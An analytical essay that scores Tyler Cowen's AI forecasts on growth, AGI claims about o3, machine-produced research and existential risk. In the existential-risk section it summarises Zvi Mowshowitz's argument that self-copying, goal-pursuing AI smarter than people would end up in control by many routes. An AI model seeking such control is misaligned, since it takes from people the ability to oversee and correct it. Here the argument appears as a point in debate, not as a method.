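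Patel's more recent counterexample was China, which grew at about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took over. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 a head and is still a middle-income country. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying existing technology, and the United States has nobody to copy. Still, China had to build power stations, ports and whole cities fast enough to sustain that growth, which suggests that physical and bureaucratic bottlenecks limit growth less than Cowen implies, at least at rates up to 10% a year.

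### What market prices imply

If investors expected to be far richer in ten years, they would save less and borrow more now, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In October 2024 Cowen found real interest rates and stock prices "startlingly normal" and concluded that markets did not expect very rapid growth soon. He made the same argument in February 2025, adding that traders do know about AI.

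Mowshowitz rejected the inference because he doesn't trust markets to price such a change correctly. The inference is also weak because prices reflect an average of investors' beliefs, so normal prices are compatible with a small chance of an explosion. They are better evidence that investors generally did not expect one.

Companies now spend as if they expect much faster growth. Big technology firms have bet $1 trillion on AI, and productivity may need to nearly triple for this to pay off, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026). But firms may also overspend for fear of falling behind rivals, so their budgets are a less reliable forecast of growth than interest rates.

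### Other forecasts

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies nine growth forecasts, including Cowen's, to US GDP. By 2035 the results differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars. Cowen's forecast is toward the low end, though Daron Acemoglu expects even less growth from AI. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) thinks people might not notice an effect as small as the one Acemoglu expects. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) quotes a higher estimate from the OECD.

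Other researchers have come close to Cowen's number. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and the median answer in every group matched his 2.5%. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and the mildest resembles his forecast.

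The highest figures come from models in which AI replaces a large part of human labor. Cunningham (2025), in *forecasts of AI growth extended*, summarizes one by Korinek and Suh. Another is GATE, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they were surprised at how quickly it produced explosive growth. In GATE, growth reaches 20% a year with AI doing 30% of tasks, whereas Jones gets a one-time gain of 19% from automating half of all inputs. The difference probably comes mostly from how easily abundant inputs can substitute for scarce ones in each model, which Cowen and Patel also disagree about.

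The forecast in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is the most awkward for Cowen because its reasoning is so close to his. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun but will affect growth only with long lags, and they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Yet their baseline implies a boost at least four times as large as Cowen's. Cowen could therefore be right about bottlenecks even if his estimate of half a percentage point is much too low.

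| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, in Harford | About 0.1 point more | Next few years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Less than 0.5 point more | By 2030 |
| Cowen | 0.5 point more | No start date |
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, median | Growth of 2.5% | By 2030 |
| OECD for the G7, in Conversable Economist | Roughly 1 point more labor productivity growth | Next decade |
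| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4% to 5% | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and Suh, in Cunningham | Growth of 18% | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE, by Epoch AI | Growth above 20% | AI automates 30% of tasks |

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US economy grew 2.2% in 2025, by the first official estimate. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

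One fast quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, because quarterly growth rates vary widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. If growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.1%, as BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports, the latest four quarters average 2.2%, the same as 2025. Growth looks slower again in the fourth quarter, at 2.9%, in the estimates that Chinn (2026) reports in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

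Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Building a data center adds to GDP even if the data center never makes anyone more productive, but construction spending raises growth only while it is rising. If spending rises from 1% of GDP to 1.5% in a year, and none of the equipment is imported, it adds half a percentage point to growth that year, which is the amount Cowen predicted. If spending then stays at 1.5%, it adds nothing to growth the following year.

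Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that about 90% of growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centers and related investment, The Economist reported. Brown also attributes part of the upward revision for the third quarter of 2026 to the AI buildout. Cowen's reasons for his forecast all concern the use of AI, so a construction boom shouldn't count as evidence for it. But the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP data can also understate how far AI's productivity benefits spread.

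Whether AI raised productivity in 2025 is disputed. In February 2026 The Economist estimated productivity growth at 1.9% and called the evidence for large gains from AI thin. The official figure was 2.2%, no better than average. To estimate AI's contribution, the magazine used the share of working hours involving generative AI, which had risen from 4.1% to 5.7%, and studies in real workplaces, which typically found gains of 15% to 30%. Multiplying the rise of 1.6 points by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 points of extra productivity growth. That is probably too high, because it assumes that people spend all the time they save on more work, and Cowen thinks they take much of it as leisure.

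*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* makes the opposite case, citing a colleague who wrote 10,000 lines of production-ready code in a day. Gains like that are real, but software accounts for only about 2% of US spending, so they take a long time to show up in national figures unless better software also speeds up other industries. AI probably raised productivity in 2025, but by less than half a percentage point.

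The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculated its latest yearly figure, 2.1%, before the BEA revised third-quarter output upward, so that figure will probably rise. A somewhat higher figure would fit Cowen's forecast but also an ordinary good year.

### Why half a point is so hard to see

Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of *s* points and AI adds *d* points to it. The average over *n* years then has a typical error of *s*/√*n*. To distinguish the boost from luck, *d* should be at least twice that error, which takes about (2*s*/*d*)² years. If *s* is 2 points, a boost of half a point would take 64 years to detect, a boost of one point would take 16, and a boost of 2.5 points, the middle of Moll and Imas's range, would take only about three. High growth could therefore refute Cowen's forecast within a few years, but confirming it would take about six decades.

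This calculation also depends on how fast the economy would have grown without AI, which economists don't know. Typical forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* put baseline growth at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The past year's growth of 2.2% could be a 1.7% baseline plus a half-point boost from AI, or a 2.2% baseline with no boost at all. The United States may have needed electricity, cars and computers just to keep growing at 2%, and AI may only be the latest invention to keep growth from falling below that rate. In that case Cowen could be right about AI's contribution, and growth would still never reach 2.5%.

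The half-point forecast cannot be scored, because Cowen gave no year by which the boost should appear and nobody can observe growth without AI.

His forecast of no explosive growth is easier to judge, because growth of 20% would be obvious within a year. It has held through the third quarter of 2026, but this was an easy test, since even most optimists expected an explosion later. Only one version of the forecast has a deadline. In Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (September 2022), Cowen rejected a prediction by the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian that US growth could rise above 20% in ten years, and that forecast is not due until 2032. He also told Patel that explosive growth is very hard to get "for any reason, AI or not," but that claim has no date and cannot be scored.

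## AGI and existential risk

Cowen forecasts modest growth even though he thinks the models are highly capable. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The same day, in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, Cowen suggested that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), writing, "I think it is AGI, seriously."

### Three claims about o3

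In the post, Cowen judged o3 to be as smart as people had expected AGI to be. He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had thought AGI would be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and suggested that he knew AGI when he saw it. He predicted that AGI, however defined, would be "not much of a social event," because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. He also expected no significant move in securities prices, because investors already knew how fast AI was progressing.

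The next day, in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he cared less about the label and didn't mind if others refused to call o3 AGI. He admitted that simple questions could trick it, but insisted that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. His examples included why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Such questions favor a model trained on so much text. They also have no answer key, so Cowen was relying on his own judgment of the answers.

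The forecast about prices was correct. American shares fell about 2% on April 16, but investors were reacting to new limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China and to a warning about tariffs from the chair of the Federal Reserve. The forecast was not trivial, since in January Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day over a cheap reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The release of o3 was not much of a social event, so that forecast held for o3. This is evidence about AGI only if o3 was AGI. People who thought o3 fell short of AGI would also have expected little public reaction.

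### Was o3 AGI?

Cowen's own test for AGI cannot be scored, because it depends on what each reader had expected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen had ignored all the existing definitions. There are several, and they lead to different answers about whether a system counts as AGI.

- AI that can do anything cognitive a person can. Marcus calls this roughly the classic definition, and o3 fails it. Colin Fraser, a persistent skeptic, found that it added largish whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time.
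- AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Very likely o3 fails this too, because most professional projects take far longer than the tasks it could finish.
- AI that earns $100 billion in profit, a threshold in a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) mentions. OpenAI was losing money when it released o3. But this definition measures a business more than a mind.
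- AI that can also handle the physical world. A chatbot fails by design, though many people treat robotics as a separate problem.
- AI that is general, in the sense that one system copes with a wide range of topics. By this definition o3 passes, but so did GPT-4 two years earlier. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI," in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

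So o3 counts as AGI only under a definition so loose that earlier models also meet it. This supports Marcus's best point, that Cowen never explained what o3 had that those models lacked. Much of the rest of his rebuttal is about Cowen's character and can be ignored.

The most striking evidence against the claim came within a week, when o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out rules from a few examples and applies them to a new case. Members of the public average 60%. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that o3 easily beat humans "pretty much across the board," although people also fail many of the puzzles, and a high score would not have shown that o3 was AGI. By the start of 2026 the best AI score had risen to 54%.

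Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School described o3 better, calling it and Google's Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that it often takes a human expert to know where to trust them. His description keeps what was right in Cowen's posts but leaves out the "across the board" claim.

Later models have further weakened the claim about o3. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month before o3. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, mostly in software, so the ratio between them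 is rough. Still, Cowen had asked how much smarter anyone expected AGI to be, and one fair answer now is smart enough to do a job that takes a skilled person about three working days, instead of one hour.

The same progress makes "I think it is AGI" much easier to defend as a description of the models of late 2026. It is also a harder test of the forecast about society. Smith (2026) wrote in *Roundup #88* that AI risk had "exploded onto the national scene" by September 2026, though growth and unemployment still looked ordinary.

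### Machine science

In *Average Is Over*, Cowen expected machines to do science that people could not follow. Machines do science now. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

So far, though, people have been able to follow the results. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the result, and Aaronson reported that human experts had read and understood the proof. A month earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had published an AI proof refuting two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. They understood the proof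 and were able to simplify and strengthen it.

The forecast has therefore come partly true. It had no date, so machines could still produce science that nobody understands. This may be least likely in mathematics, because a proof consists of reasons, whereas a model that predicts how a drug behaves can be useful without an explanation.

Cowen returned to this theme in March 2026 with a monograph, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. Marginalism is the method, dating from the 1870s, of explaining choices by the cost and benefit of one more unit. Cowen expects it to dwindle. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) quotes one of his arguments, that engineers built language models while mostly ignoring linguists and philosophers, and got better models of language than almost anyone expected.

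New Savanna objects that a system can produce excellent language without explaining how language works. Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research* adds that theory is more than formal modeling, because it includes the habit of asking what became cheaper and which bottleneck moved, and that AI should make this habit more valuable. Cowen's argument that bottlenecks reduce the value of extra intelligence supports this objection, because it is itself marginalist. The forecast that marginalism will decline cannot be scored because it has no date or measure.

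### Machine economics

Cowen used to keep a list of hard economics questions for testing models. By October 2024 he had abandoned it as too easy. He told Patel he "would not be shocked" if an AI model regularly beat human experts on such questions in less than three years. He compared himself to Garry Kasparov during his first match against the chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov won that match but lost the second. The three years end in October 2027, but the remark cannot be scored because it is compatible with either outcome.

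The evidence since then mostly favors the idea behind it. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a study in which AI reviewers ranked empirical work by AI agents and human researchers, and placed the humans last. Two of the three reviewing models were also contestants, which is a reason for caution, but all three produced the same order. Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election.

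Writing a whole research paper is harder for AI. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist on an audit of 1,000 papers written entirely by AI. An AI verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, some serious enough to invalidate the main result. For comparison, The Economist and the verification firm Refine checked 100 papers that the top five economics journals accepted in 2026, and about one in ten contained a grave error.

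The comparison favors the human papers, because papers accepted by top journals have been through years of seminars and refereeing, while the AI papers were raw output. The AI papers are also old for this field, since Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project generated them between January and April 2026. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best model in February missed about one planted error in six, and that by July a model caught 99%, although detection gets worse when a paper contains several errors. A system that checked its own drafts with a verifier like that should produce far fewer bad papers. Ordinary published work has errors too. *Merging LLMs and economics research* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a study in which AI reran the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460, though a discrepancy can be trivial.

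Reliability remains a problem, even outside economics. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, EconoTimes reported in December (*Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, 2026). AI also seems weaker at ideas than at execution. In one experiment that The Economist describes, the AI papers fell short of published ones mostly in their ideas.

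Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, has had a much better experience. He has built a system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he calls such papers "decent" and thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. He estimates that AI could do 95% of his first job at the council, in the 1990s, but not the chair's job, which consists largely of meetings, testimony and persuasion.

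Furman and the auditors may both be right, because a paper can look decent and still have a fatal flaw in its data. Furman's view would be more convincing if economists had already stopped hiring assistants. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers and found that the share thanking a research assistant had fallen only from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after. But papers appear long after the research is done, so these data would barely reflect the effect of 2026's agents.

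Cowen's 2013 forecast that machines would do economic research has come true, though someone still has to check the research. He now expects that in some cases the paper will "fade" into the background, presumably because readers will be able to rerun and extend the analysis. That forecast cannot be scored because it has no date.

### The case for taking the plunge

In a December 2022 talk quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), Cowen treated the fear of AI mainly as a sociological puzzle, asking how it had become mixed up with effective altruists' work against malaria. He gave his full argument on March 27, 2023, in the post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press reprinted that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. His argument is roughly as follows.

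1. Americans have lived through an unusual calm, with little radical technological change and with American power keeping them safe. The calm is ending whatever happens to AI, so nobody can choose to keep things as they are.
2. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. Every specific scenario, including extinction, is therefore unlikely. People who argue about it at length grow more pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the way a working society hangs together.
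3. People could not foresee the effects of fire or the printing press either. The press contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but nobody would undo it.
4. If America waits, it may get a "more Chinese" version of the problem of aligning AI with human values, and no international agreement is available.

Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge," but he also supported work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

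Noah Smith liked the essay but rejected its opening premise, because he thought the world had already been living with radical technological change for over a decade (Smith 2023). The premise also fits poorly with Cowen's other forecasts. The essay predicts that AI will "panic many of us" and upset most people's lives, but two years later Cowen described AGI as not much of a social event. He could reconcile the two views by saying that the upheaval will take decades, but in 2023 he thought radical uncertainty would arrive "probably pretty soon."

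In the essay, Cowen objects to nine-part arguments that rest on concepts from old blog posts, but he doesn't demand that worriers produce formal models. He came closest in May, when he argued on a podcast that they needed to make a more convincing case (EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). That puts the burden of proof on them, but it is a strange thing to ask if no one can foresee these futures, because a model of AI in 2060 would then be no more trustworthy than an essay about it.

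### Two replies

Alexander named the second premise the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tried three ways of repairing it and rejected them all.

- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the base rate is low. But a more intelligent species has repeatedly replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate near 100%, and Cowen offers no reason to prefer one comparison to the other.
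- Extinction is one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is 1%. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone can lower the number by inventing more of them. Alexander imagines people calmly listing the harmless reasons why a 100-mile alien starship might be approaching Earth.
- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so the chance is zero. Doctors made this mistake early in 2020, when they treated a lack of studies as evidence that the coronavirus did not spread between people.

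Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained, fairly, that Cowen would say only "distant possibility," which could mean anything. Alexander's rule that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50% is harder to defend. It treats "true" and "false" as equally likely simply because there are two of them, much like the counting he had just criticized.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "specific," arguing that extinction does not need a particular chain of events. In his view, if machines become smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves, and pursue goals that people give them, they will end up in control by many routes, and most of the results will be terrible. He also rejected the comparison with fire and the press, because those tools extended human intelligence, whereas AI could replace it in steering the world. A race with China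 might make the gamble unavoidable, but it would not make it safer.

This argument is the strongest reply to Cowen because it starts from the premise that nobody can predict the details. But it also rests on the claim that most outcomes are bad, which depends on how one counts outcomes. Developers shape their models deliberately, so counting all possible machine minds is weak evidence about the ones they will build. Neither side has a reliable way to estimate the probability of catastrophe when so little is known.

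The replies weaken Cowen's forecast more than his advice. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might still go ahead if the alternative were a rival's less careful AI. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to use and that nobody could prevent GPT-5, but he objected to pretending that an undefined risk is close to zero.

### What survival shows

Cowen's statement that "we should take the plunge" and his support for alignment research are advice, so neither gets a verdict. His claim that existential risk is a distant possibility is a forecast, but he gives no probability or date, so it cannot be scored. AI's later achievements in mathematics and software bear out his claim that AI would end the long absence of radical technological change.

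Humanity's survival since 2023 is very weak evidence for Cowen. If Alexander's 33% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of surviving the 3.7 years from March 2023 to December 2026 would be about 95% (0.67^(3.7/30)). With a 30-year risk of 1%, it would be 99.9%. Survival therefore favors the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, and by even less if the danger comes late, when AI is more powerful. A much better test is whether safety methods keep working as models improve.

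Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction now give dates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected extinction by 2030. Marcus ridiculed the idea that o3 was AGI, yet he shares Cowen's doubts about imminent doom, so a person's view of how capable AI is does not determine how dangerous they think it is.

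### The investment challenge

*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that Cowen has also challenged the worriers to make forecasts that people could invest in. The challenge is appealing because a person who bets money has to say what will happen and when.

Matthew Yglesias answered that people worried about AI safety mostly advise him to buy investments. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off, and some recommend options that pay only if the whole stock market rises a lot. They believe that AI will transform the world and that it might then kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. Yglesias conceded that it was "a little embarrassing" for them that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

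The answer is good because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die. Rising share prices can be evidence that AI will be powerful, but not that it will be safe. Cowen's challenge makes more sense for disasters that would leave the markets open. Someone who expects an AI-assisted cyberattack to cripple the banks next year could buy options that pay if bank shares collapse, and would lose money if the attack never came.
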